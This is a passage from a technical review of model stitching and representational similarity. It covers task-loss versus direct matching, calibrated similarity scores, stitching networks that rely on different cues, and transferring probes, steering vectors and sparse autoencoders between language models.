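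Direct matching penalizes errors of the same length equally in every direction, even if one direction has no effect on the later layers and another has a large effect, whereas task-loss matching penalizes only errors that affect the output. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited the map to rank 4, 8 or 16, task-loss matching gave higher accuracy than direct least-squares matching, which suggests that the directions with the most variance are not always the ones the later layers depend on.

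They usually started task-loss training from the least-squares solution. As the stitched network's performance improved, the fit to the receiver's activations got worse. The fit was bound to worsen because least squares had already made it as good as possible, but the result shows that matching activations and performing the task are conflicting aims. Lenc and Vedaldi had seen the same conflict with maps that undo a vertical flip of the image. In the deeper layers, sparse regression reconstructed the features more accurately, while the map trained on the task classified the images much better.

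Athanasiadis and colleagues think task-loss matching may be too forgiving and direct matching too harsh. They propose an intermediate objective that compares the stitched network's activations with the receiver's own at the stitch and at each later layer before the output.

### The early stitching results

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching using AlexNet, an early image classifier. They replaced its first layers with those of other networks and trained a linear map to connect the two parts on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet alone misclassified 43% of the test images. The table gives the error of the stitched networks.

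| Last layer replaced | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |

Without a trained map, the error was above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold a generic description of the image, while later layers are more specific to the task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test whether all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They measured the stitching penalty, which is the increase in the receiver's error after the replacement. For pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting point and training samples, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at every layer. When one network was trained with human labels and the other without,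 the penalty was up to 5 points.

Replacing the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with layers trained on 25,000 improved it, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. A symmetric measure of similarity could not have shown this difference between directions. Bansal and colleagues saw the results as evidence that better networks learn better versions of the same representations.

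Csiszárik and colleagues independently stitched networks that differed only in initialisation. Task-loss matching nearly preserved the accuracy of ResNet-20, a common image classifier, while least squares worked well at many layers but failed at others. They also showed that a stitch can keep the accuracy without preserving the geometry. They stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the map to keep the accuracy while lowering centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score. Linear CKA is ‖SᵀR‖² / (‖SᵀS‖ ‖RᵀR‖), which equals 1 when two representations differ only by a rotation and a uniform rescaling. CKA fell below 0.7 while the accuracy barely changed.

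### When a layer looks less similar to itself than to another layer

These early experiments mostly stitched corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tried every pair of layers in 16 small image classifiers. They found that a layer could replace almost any layer that came proportionally earlier in the receiver, though they had expected it to match only a few nearby ones. They suspected that the map was "hacking" the receiver with unusual activations, but comparing the distances between activations was inconclusive.

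Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten copies each of a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and compared every block with every other. Each block should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the block in the same position when compared with another copy. The table shows how often each score picked the right block. Direct matching appears twice because one can score it by the stitched network's accuracy or by the remaining distance to the receiver's activations. PWCCA is a weighted version of mean CCA.

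| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two copies, ResNet | Two copies, transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
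| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching often rated a block as more similar to a different block than to itself, even though training started from a direct match that did not make this error. No score was reliable across two transformers.

Suppose, for example, that the receiver's late layers add two coordinates and output "animal" if the sum is positive, and that both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 for real pictures. A late layer of the sender might hold only the class, as c = 1 or c = −1. Task-loss matching can map c to (10c, 10c). The stitched network is then always right and very confident, but the receiver never produces such vectors from real pictures. Direct matching would map c to the receiver's average vector for that class, and the differences between pictures of the same class would show up as error.

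To check for this, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise each layer's normal activations. In most cases, including some where a layer was stitched to itself, the detectors could almost perfectly separate the output of task-loss matching from normal activations. Direct matching produced normal-looking activations whenever the stitched network was accurate. The accuracy of networks stitched by direct matching was also among the scores that best tracked what linear probes could read from a layer.

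Success with task-loss matching is therefore weak evidence of similarity, and the method can even connect networks that rely on different information. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) explains that the map needs to produce only a small set of sufficient representations for each behaviour, and can ignore the receiver's normal variation. Balogh and Jelasity still consider the method suitable for showing dissimilarity, since a map trained directly on the task should find a working connection if one exists. However, Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from a random starting point sometimes got stuck in a poor solution, so a failed match needs to be interpreted with some care.

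The two kinds of score are related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error of a stitched model from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, so alignment can be used to infer stitching performance. Inferring alignment from stitching performance is unsafe, as the networks with low CKA and high accuracy show.

### Baselines for a score

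A high score may come from the method rather than the models. Several comparisons can reveal this.

If a map works as well from a network with random weights as from a trained sender, the sender's training cannot explain the map's success. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for untrained senders, especially at later layers. Hernandez and colleagues found that stitches involving random networks could still do well near the input, where the map can undo the little processing done so far. A good stitch at the first layer is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned similar things.

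Shuffling the pairings, so that each input's vector in one model is matched with a different input's vector in the other, destroys any real relation but keeps the width and variance of both representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many common scores stay well above zero after shuffling. For unrelated Gaussian vectors of width d and n inputs, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs this gives 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096, so wider models score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. Mean CCA has the same problem and, by the counting argument above, equals 1 once both widths reach the number of inputs.

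Scores based on nearest neighbours are less affected by width. Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement finds the k inputs closest to each input in each model and measures how much the two lists overlap. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs.

*Choosing the best layers.* Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 pairs, so chance raises the highest score more than it would for shallow models. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model and repeat the whole search after each shuffle.

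They then calibrate the score. If τ is the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and the highest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

A wide pair of models with a raw score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.81 gets a corrected score of 0.21, while a narrow pair with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.44 gets 0.29, so the correction reverses their order. The method assumes inputs are interchangeable, so tokens from the same text need a more restricted shuffle. An R² measured on new inputs needs the correction less, since shuffled pairs normally score zero or below, but choosing the best of many layers can inflate it too.

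When a map is used to transfer a steering vector between models, the control is a random vector of the same length. Armstrong and colleagues used such controls for the refusal direction. They are easy to beat because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions may lie mostly outside the few dimensions in which activations vary. The vector for an unrelated concept is a harder control to beat.

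### What remains of convergence after calibration

Calibration changes the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues repeated an influential comparison of language and vision models, using 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of models. In the original comparison, more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. The table gives the correlation between this similarity and the language model's capability.

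| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global convergence largely disappears, but that models increasingly place the same inputs close to each other. The global result may partly reflect a lack of data. The widest representations had eight times as many dimensions as inputs, which leaves little room for a real relation to exceed the chance level. Gröger and colleagues describe their results as the presence or absence of evidence, not proof.

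*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. The nearest-neighbour score is local and does not depend on exact distances, whereas CKA is global and does. The paper therefore introduces a global score that does not depend on exact distances. It measures how many links two models' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs.

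After calibration, this global score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.97. You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. Under a moderate requirement, which reduces a link's weight to 0.39 if its relative length differs by 10%, the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%. Part of this drop is automatic, but the upward trend with capability also flattened at both scales as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative. The models seem to agree increasingly on which inputs belong together, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

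Neither result shows whether a linear map exists between two models. Two models could be related by an exact invertible linear map and still disagree about neighbours, because such a map can change which points are closest. For example, (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2), but multiplying the first coordinate by 10 makes (0, 2) closer. Two models could also agree about most neighbours without being linearly related, such as when one model's points lie on a flat sheet and the other's lie on the same sheet gently curved. These experiments also compared language models with vision models, so they provide little evidence about pairs of language models. For those, the error of a fitted map on new texts is the more direct test.

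## Stitching networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained networks to use different information, such as the colour of a picture or the shape in it. Most of the pairs could still be stitched together, although researchers often take a successful stitch as a sign that two networks capture similar information. Identifiability theory explains much of this result, because a network with ten possible outputs leaves almost all of its final representation undetermined.

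### Colour networks and digit networks

Smith and colleagues call two representations similar only if they capture the same patterns in the input. By this standard, a network that recognises birds by song and one that recognises them by appearance have different representations, even if the two networks always agree on the species. The distinction matters because networks often learn shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere.

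To control which cue a network learned, they made four versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using ten background colours, and trained ResNet-18 networks on each.

| Training set | Pictures | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlated | Each digit always has the same background colour | The digit, which the colour also reveals |
| Digit | Digits on random colours | The digit |
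| Colour | Digits on random colours | The colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain patches of colour | The colour |

The stitch was a convolution that applied the same matrix at every position of the image, with a normalisation step before and after. Once trained, the whole stitch was an affine map. Smith and colleagues cut the networks before each of the four main blocks and before the final classifier, and trained the stitch by task-loss matching on the correct labels. They called two networks compatible at a layer if the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver alone.

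The first experiment used Correlated pictures to train and test every stitch. The table gives the accuracy on these pictures for cuts before the first block.

| Network | Alone | As sender into the Digit network | As receiver from the Digit network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

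Networks that had learned to use only colour were compatible at every cut with the Digit network, which had learned to ignore colour. The scores are also inconsistent with the idea that a stitch shows which representation is better, because the Colour-Only and Digit networks each improved the other. Even stitching the Digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitch did more than translate between two sets of coordinates.

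These senders might have passed on the shape of the digit without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitch on plain colour patches, with a Colour-Only sender and a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits. The receiver alone classified digits with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every cut, labelling red as "0" and green as "1" although no picture contained a digit. Its accuracy was one percentage point higher because ten colours are easier to tell apart than ten handwritten digits, not because the sender's representation is better.

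They then replaced the sender with random noise. They drew a random vector for each of the ten classes and made 6,000 noisy copies of each as training data. These clusters also stitched successfully into the Digit network.

Larger networks gave more varied results. Smith and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, on recordings of ten bird species turned into pictures of their sound frequencies, and on Stylized ImageNet, which makes texture an unhelpful cue so that networks have to rely on shape. The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except that the Stylized ImageNet network was tested on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

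| Sender and receiver | First cut | Third cut | Fifth cut | Before the classifier | Receiver alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 noise clusters into ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into bird song | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

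The bird-song receiver was compatible with the ImageNet sender only when stitched just before the classifier. Smith and colleagues trained these stitches briefly and without tuning, so some failures at early layers might disappear with more training.

They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to produce the answer "8". This worked at the later layers. The network must represent 7 and 8 differently to tell them apart, but the stitch could turn either one into the other.

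### Why ten clusters can go anywhere

Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches work because the sender's representations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. They do not derive this from identifiability theory, but a short argument makes it precise for a stitch just before the classifier, where the network represents each picture as a single vector.

The sender's average vectors for the ten classes are like the small sets of prompts that a linear map can fit to any targets. An affine map can send them exactly to any ten targets in the receiver's space if they are affinely independent, meaning that their differences from one of them are linearly independent. This requires at least nine dimensions, and a ResNet-18 has 512 at this point. Ten random vectors in 512 dimensions are affinely independent with probability one, so an affine map can fit them as exactly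 as it fits the averages from a trained network.

Three colours in two dimensions are enough for an example.

| Colour | Sender's average | Receiver's vector for the desired answer | Target if the answers shift by one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | (0, 0) | "0": (1, 4) | "1": (3, 0) |
| Green | (2, 0) | "1": (3, 0) | "2": (5, 5) |
| Blue | (0, 1) | "2": (5, 5) | "0": (1, 4) |

Multiplying by the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (−2, 1) and then adding (1, 4) sends each colour to the vector for the desired answer. Multiplying instead by the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (2.5, 4) and then adding (3, 0) produces the shifted answers. Red is no more suitable for "0" than for "1".

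If a picture's vector differs from its class average by *e*, and the map's matrix is *M*, the map sends the vector to the target plus *Me*. The answer is right if *Me* is too small to cross one of the receiver's decision boundaries. Accuracy therefore depends on how far apart the clusters are compared with their spread. In a test at an intermediate layer of a digit network, Smith and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% when they increased the radius of the noise clusters from 0.5 to 1.

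The receiver hardly matters when the stitch is placed just before the classifier. If the receiver's final layer multiplies by a matrix W and the stitch multiplies the sender's features h by S, the stitched network computes WSh. As long as the rows of W are linearly independent, WS can be any matrix of the right shape, so training the stitch is the same as training a new linear classifier on the sender's features. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves a version of this for squared error, in which the lowest stitching error equals the sender's own lowest error. The 88.4% for ImageNet and bird song therefore shows that a linear classifier can separate ten kinds of ImageNet picture using ImageNet features, and is not evidence about the bird-song network's features.

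### What ten outputs can identify

Even if the stitched network reproduced the receiver's probabilities exactly, instead of only matching its accuracy, this would identify at most nine of the representation's 512 dimensions, up to a linear map, because there are only ten classes. The remaining dimensions could encode the slant of the handwriting, the colour of the background or nothing.

A language model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, by contrast, can satisfy the diversity condition. If it does, a stitched model that reproduced all the receiver's log ratios after every text would have to pass the same vectors to the last layer as the receiver does. The argument about class averages also does not apply, because an affine map from 768 dimensions can send at most 769 independent points to arbitrary targets, far fewer than the 50,000 tokens.

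A large vocabulary makes the test stricter only if the test compares all the logits. In a test that checks only the most likely token, a stitch between unrelated representations might pass for many tokens. A 768-by-768 matrix has about 590,000 adjustable entries, and each of the 50,000 clusters would only need its own token to score highest, which is much less demanding than reaching an exact target.

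The argument also does not carry over directly to earlier layers of an image network. Before the second block, a ResNet-18 represents a digit picture with 64 numbers at each of 49 positions, or 3,136 in total. An unrestricted matrix on all of them would have almost 10 million entries, but the convolutional stitch applies one 64-by-64 matrix separately at each position. This stitch can't move information between positions, so it can't produce arbitrary targets.

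This makes the success of the colour patches at early layers more surprising. A plain patch looks the same everywhere, so apart from effects at the edges, the stitch can only produce activations that are the same at every position, and these cannot contain the outline of a digit. The receiver's later layers must therefore give confident answers to activations quite unlike those from real digits, and training the stitch finds such activations. Similarly, Balogh and Jelasity's detectors could usually tell the output of task-loss matching from normal activations. The effect also depends on the receiver, which may be why noise failed at the first two cuts of the ImageNet network and gave erratic results in some networks with another architecture, VGG19.

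### How much the unusual tasks matter

In the most striking cases, the stitch learned to perform a different task from the receiver's. The receiver had been trained to recognise digits, but the stitched network was tested on identifying colours or the labels of noise clusters. Earlier work had trained and tested the stitch on the task that both networks shared. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they departed from this practice, and they did so deliberately because it was the only way to be sure that no information about digits reached the receiver.

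These cases prove that a stitch can attach new meanings to a receiver's outputs, but not that ordinary comparisons give misleading results. A researcher comparing two digit networks on digits would never train the stitch to map red to "0". The usual control with an untrained sender would also have revealed the problem with the colour result, since the stitched network still reached 100% at every cut when Smith and colleagues tried it.

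The criticism still holds for ordinary comparisons when the data contain a shortcut. The first experiment followed the usual procedure, with one set of pictures and one set of labels that suited both networks, and found the Colour and Digit networks compatible. Information about the digit's shape may have passed through the colour network, or the stitch may have used the colour. Either way, the test did not show that the two networks relied on different cues. The transfer from ImageNet to Stylized ImageNet is a more realistic example, because the receiver could already classify 60% of the pictures.

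Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same weakness using CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained one network on photographs with a few added pixels whose colour gave away the class, and stitched it into a receiver network trained on normal photographs. Without the pixels, the first network was barely better than chance, while the receiver classified the photographs about equally well with or without them. The stitched network still agreed closely with the receiver at the deep layers, whether the stitch was trained to match the correct labels, the receiver's outputs or its activations.

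A simple check is to break the link between the cues after training the stitch. For example, one could test a stitched colour-and-digit network on digits with random backgrounds and see whether its answers follow the colour or the digit. Athanasiadis and colleagues ran such a check with pixels that neither network had seen in training, giving each class's pixels to another class. In standard stitching, agreement with the receiver fell considerably, so the stitch itself had learned to use the pixels.

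### Information about the label, in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, accept the results of Smith and colleagues but make the narrower claim that stitching measures information about the task, not about the input.

Usable information is how much a representation lowers the best achievable prediction loss when the predictor must come from a fixed family, such as linear functions. For ten equally common digits, the best loss without any input is log 10, or 2.30 nats. If the best linear predictor lowers it to 0.10 nats, the representation contains 2.20 nats of linearly usable information about the digit. A representation might encode the digit nonlinearly and have almost no linearly usable information about it.

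Almudévar and Ortega prove that, for a fixed receiver and a fixed family of stitches, the usable information about the label that the receiver's representation adds to the sender's is

max(0, lowest loss of the stitched network − loss of the receiver alone).

If the receiver alone has a loss of 0.05 nats and the best stitched network has a loss of 0.25, the sender lacks 0.20 nats of the information that this receiver can use for this task. If the stitched network does at least as well as the receiver alone, the sender has all of that information.

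A single stitch tests only whether the sender contains the information the receiver uses. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch each pair in both directions. They score each direction by dividing the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's, and give the pair the lower of the two scores. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, they found that the two directions often gave quite different scores.

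This requirement rules out the match between ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet, where stitching worked in only one direction. The reverse direction failed against the receiver's 76.1% on its own task but would have passed against its 7.2% on stylized pictures, so the verdict depends on the baseline. The requirement does not rule out the match between colour and digit networks, which could be stitched both ways. It also would not reliably exclude the noise clusters. One could train a classifier on them and stitch a digit network into it, and by the argument about class averages, this should work just before the classifier. On the Correlated pictures, colour and shape provide the same information about the label, so the score is correct about the label and misleads only if it is taken as evidence about the input.

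A finer task is a stricter test of whether two representations are equivalent. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations are equivalent for one task, they are also equivalent for any coarser task that merges some of its answers, provided the family of predictors allows the merging. In CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, similarity on the broader classes was almost always at least as high as on the original ones. Reconstructing the input is the finest task, and two representations that pass this test in both directions are equivalent for every task that depends only on the input.

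A finer task, with 100 labels that each combine a digit and a colour, could distinguish the colour network from the digit network. If digit and colour varied independently, a sender that had discarded the digit could be right at most 10% of the time. But training a network on colour does not guarantee that it discards the digit. Smith and colleagues found that linear classifiers could read greyscale digits from an untrained ResNet-18 with 98% accuracy near the input and 83% just before the network's own classifier. The finer task might therefore fail to distinguish the networks at early layers.

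### Comparing only what controls behaviour

An ordinary stitch replaces the receiver's whole vector and can use information from any direction in the sender, including directions that have no effect on the sender's own output. *Model Alignment Search* addresses this by looking for a part of each network's representation that controls its behaviour, and exchanging only that part.

It learns a rotation for each network, with a uniform rescaling, so that the relevant information ends up in the first few coordinates. If h₁ is the sender's vector, h₂ is the receiver's vector for another input, and D keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new vector for two networks of equal width is

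Q₂⁻¹[(I − D)Q₂h₂ + DQ₁h₁].

For example, if the rotated vectors are (5, 2) in the sender and (3, 7) in the receiver, and only the first coordinate is relevant, the receiver continues with (5, 7). The exchange succeeds if the receiver then behaves as the sender would have. The method trains on exchanges in both directions between the networks and on exchanges between two inputs within the same network. It then reports the accuracy of the worst direction. Exchanges within a network encourage the selected coordinates to control that network's own behaviour.

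The paper tested this on small recurrent networks that had to count symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Ordinary stitches worked almost perfectly even with matrices of rank 2, while exchanging the relevant parts needed about four dimensions. The method also showed that networks trained on different counting tasks, such as rounding the number to a multiple of three, represented numbers differently.

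This approach should rule out stitches that depend on leaked information, such as the shape of a digit that a colour network passes on without using. It also excludes the noise clusters in their original form, because they have no behaviour to control. It would probably not distinguish the colour and digit networks near the output if the experimenter used only Correlated pictures. Each network has a part that determines which of the ten answers it gives, and exchanging these parts could give the right answer every time. The paper does not test such a pair. It also warns that the method cannot guarantee that the selected coordinates are free of irrelevant activity.

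### Testing what the sender ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose invariance-aware stitching for networks that use different cues. The method checks whether inputs that have the same representation in the sender also have the same representation in the receiver.

1. *Find a lookalike.* Take a training picture x and start from a picture x′ of random noise. Adjust the pixels of x′ over 200 steps until the sender's representation of x′ at the cut almost equals its representation of x.
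2. *Ask the receiver.* Run the complete receiver on x′ and record its outputs or its activations.
3. *Train the stitch.* Feed x′ to the sender and train the stitch to reproduce what the receiver computed from x′.
4. *Test on normal pictures.* Measure how closely the stitched network's probabilities agree with those of the receiver.

Suppose the sender represents only colour and x is a 0 on a red background. The lookalike x′ may be a red picture with no recognisable digit. A digit network's output for x′ will be arbitrary, and its outputs for different red pictures may conflict. The stitch then has no consistent rule to learn and performs badly on normal pictures.

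Training the stitch on the correct labels would not reveal that the networks use different information. The sender can hardly distinguish x′ from x, and both have the same label, so the stitch would learn almost the same map as before. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed that stitches trained on labels still made the networks look similar.

When the stitch learned from the receiver instead, agreement between the network trained on coloured pixels and the normal network quickly fell to chance. The method also largely stopped stitches from using pixels that neither network had seen. It rules out the kind of match that Smith and colleagues found between colour and digit networks, at least in the CIFAR-10 version. The shifted digits also fail, because the receiver's own output for a 7 is "7", not "8". The method cannot be applied to noise clusters, because they have no input pictures to adjust.

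The test may be too strict. Agreement also fell, though less sharply, for two networks that differed only in their random starting point. The lookalikes start as noise and need not resemble photographs, so two networks could use the same cues in every real picture and still disagree about the lookalikes. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs agreed more than ordinary ones, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from quirks that such training removes. In one large vision transformer, the version that matches the receiver's outputs failed to show that a network was identical to itself.

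Athanasiadis and colleagues note that there is no independent standard of similarity to check their scores against. They studied only image classifiers, and their method would need some changes to work on language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually.

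## Transferring probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A stitch that passes one language model's whole activation vector to another can succeed by using any information in that vector. Transferring a single probe or steering vector is a narrower test, because it carries over only one direction. If that direction serves the same function in the second model, both models may use the same concept, but there are other explanations.

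A steering vector may have an effect that any vector of the same length would have had. For example, a vector that stops a model from writing insecure code may simply have disrupted the model. Researchers test for this with control directions, such as random vectors.

Another is that the map has copied the receiver's own steering vector. Suppose we fit a linear map M on the same harmful and harmless prompts that define the steering vector, and there are fewer prompts than dimensions. M can then send each prompt's vector s in the sender exactly to its vector r in the receiver. It therefore also sends the difference between the sender's averages to the difference between the receiver's averages:

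M(mean s for harmful − mean s for harmless) = mean r for harmful − mean r for harmless.

The right-hand side is the steering vector we would have computed directly in the receiver. Any linearly independent sender vectors give this result, so a sender with random weights would work equally well. A map fitted on unrelated text cannot reproduce the receiver's steering vector in this way.

Finally, if the receiver's vectors for these prompts differ mainly by whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, a researcher could find the direction in the receiver without a sender. A successful transfer would then still be evidence of a correspondence, but it would not save any work.

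### Folding two maps into a sparse autoencoder

Chen and colleagues transferred whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs) between a small and a large model of the same family. They jointly fitted two affine maps, an "up" map Uh + a from the small model to the large one and a "down" map Dh + c in the other direction. The loss is the sum of four squared errors, one for each map's predictions and one for each round trip from one model to the other and back. They fitted the maps on general web text by direct matching, which avoids running the later layers during training.

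An SAE for the small model takes a vector h, computes feature activations z = σ(Eh + e), and reconstructs h as Wz + d. The function σ sets most activations to zero. To use the SAE on a vector from the large model, we map the vector into the small model's space, apply the SAE, and map the result back.

1. *Map down.* The small model's version of the vector is Dh + c.
2. *Encode.* The feature activations are z = σ(E(Dh + c) + e) = σ(EDh + Ec + e).
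3. *Decode.* The SAE rebuilds the small model's vector as Wz + d.
4. *Map up.* The large model's version is U(Wz + d) + a = UWz + Ud + a.

The whole computation has the form of an SAE for the large model, with encoder ED, decoder UW, and biases Ec + e and Ud + a. It no longer needs the small model. The transfer multiplies the encoder by D and the decoder by U, which matches the rules for probes and steering vectors if D is the inverse of U. D and U can't be exact inverses when the models have different widths, but the round-trip errors in the loss push them as close to being inverses as possible.

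The transferred SAE can read and write only as many dimensions as the small model has. For example, suppose U maps (p, q) in the small model to (p + q, q, 0) in the large one, and D maps (x, y, z) in the large model to (x − y, y) in the small one. D then maps the large model's vector (3, 2, 5) to (1, 2). Even if the SAE reconstructs (1, 2) perfectly, U maps it to (3, 2, 0), and the 5 is lost.

The table gives each model's loss in nats per token, the loss of the stitched networks, and the share of variance the SAE leaves unexplained before any further training.

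| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers joined | 3 and 4 | 6 and 10 | 20 and 33 |
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small into large | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large into small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Variance unexplained, original SAE | 17% | 11% | 21% |
| Variance unexplained, transferred SAE | 52% | 39% | 42% |

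Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the stitched network. This fits the result for GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium, which performs almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone. In the other five cases the stitched network is clearly worse than either model, so the map must also lose something that the later layers need. Mapping the small model's vectors into the large model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1%, but this is weak evidence that the models are similar, because the round trip uses none of the large model's layers and a wider space can store the small model's vectors in any arrangement.

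The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than an SAE that started from random weights. That figure includes fitting the maps, which takes only about 1% of the computation of a full SAE training run. However, training the small model's SAE takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the large model's, so the method saves computation only for someone who already has the small SAE or wants both. With small dictionaries, fitting the maps could take more computation than it saved.

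The features of the transferred SAE also changed direction less during further training than randomly initialised ones. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the features started near their final positions. But SAE training has many local optima, so an SAE may stay near another model's features because it started there. Random initialisation is also a weak baseline, since any directions along which the large model's activations vary might be a better starting point than random ones.

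### Probes and response language

Chen and colleagues then transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight classification datasets. A probe trained on the small model's full representation, applied to the large model's vectors after the down map, was about as accurate as a probe trained on the large model. They also tried probes on up to 50 SAE features. Without retraining, these beat probes on random features in most datasets, but did poorly on two that involved programming languages and human languages. Retraining on the same transferred features made them almost as accurate as probes on the large model's own SAE. The map was fitted to web text, not to these probes, and the comparison with random features shows that an arbitrary choice of features is not enough. But retraining uses labelled examples in the large model, so the retrained probes show only that the transferred features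 contain the information.

For steering, they used the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2 and 20 European languages. For each language, the steering vector v was the average activation on text in that language minus the average on its English translation, scaled to length 1. At each token, they set the activation's component along v to its usual value for text in that language. After a transfer, they measured this usual value again in the receiver. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language for 163 English prompts that did not mention it. Without steering, at most 1% of answers were in the intended language.

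| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

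Transfer worked well for a few large languages but barely worked for most of the smaller ones. Languages more common on the web tended to transfer better.

The averages for the 9B model make the transfer look better than it was. The model's own vectors almost never worked for nine languages, including French and Italian, although the 2B model's own vectors worked for all nine. These nine are consecutive in the alphabetical list of language codes, from French to Romanian, which looks more like a technical fault than a property of the model. Among the other 11 languages, the 9B model's own vectors succeeded 54% of the time and the transferred ones 18%. Chen and colleagues summarise transfer as the transferred vector's success divided by that of the model's own vector, capped at 1. On this measure, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese count as perfect transfers into the 9B model because its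 own vectors failed.

The experiments did not include random directions, but a generic disturbance is very unlikely to make a model answer in Greek, so the successes are good evidence that the map carries something specific to the language. Transferring a steering vector doesn't save any labelling, though, because setting its strength already requires running the receiver on text in that language, and the same text could be used to compute a steering vector directly in the receiver.

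Steering the chat versions of the two models to follow formatting instructions worked less well. Transferred vectors never beat native ones, and vectors from the small model generally had weak effects in the large one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the special tokens that mark chat turns are the cause. The steering vectors came from the last token of a chat prompt, while the maps were fitted on ordinary web text without such tokens. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples.

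### Which SAE features transfer

To find out what the maps transfer, Chen and colleagues scored each feature by multiplying its activation by its direct effect on the next token's logit. They correlated these scores between the original SAE in the small model and the transferred SAE in the large one.

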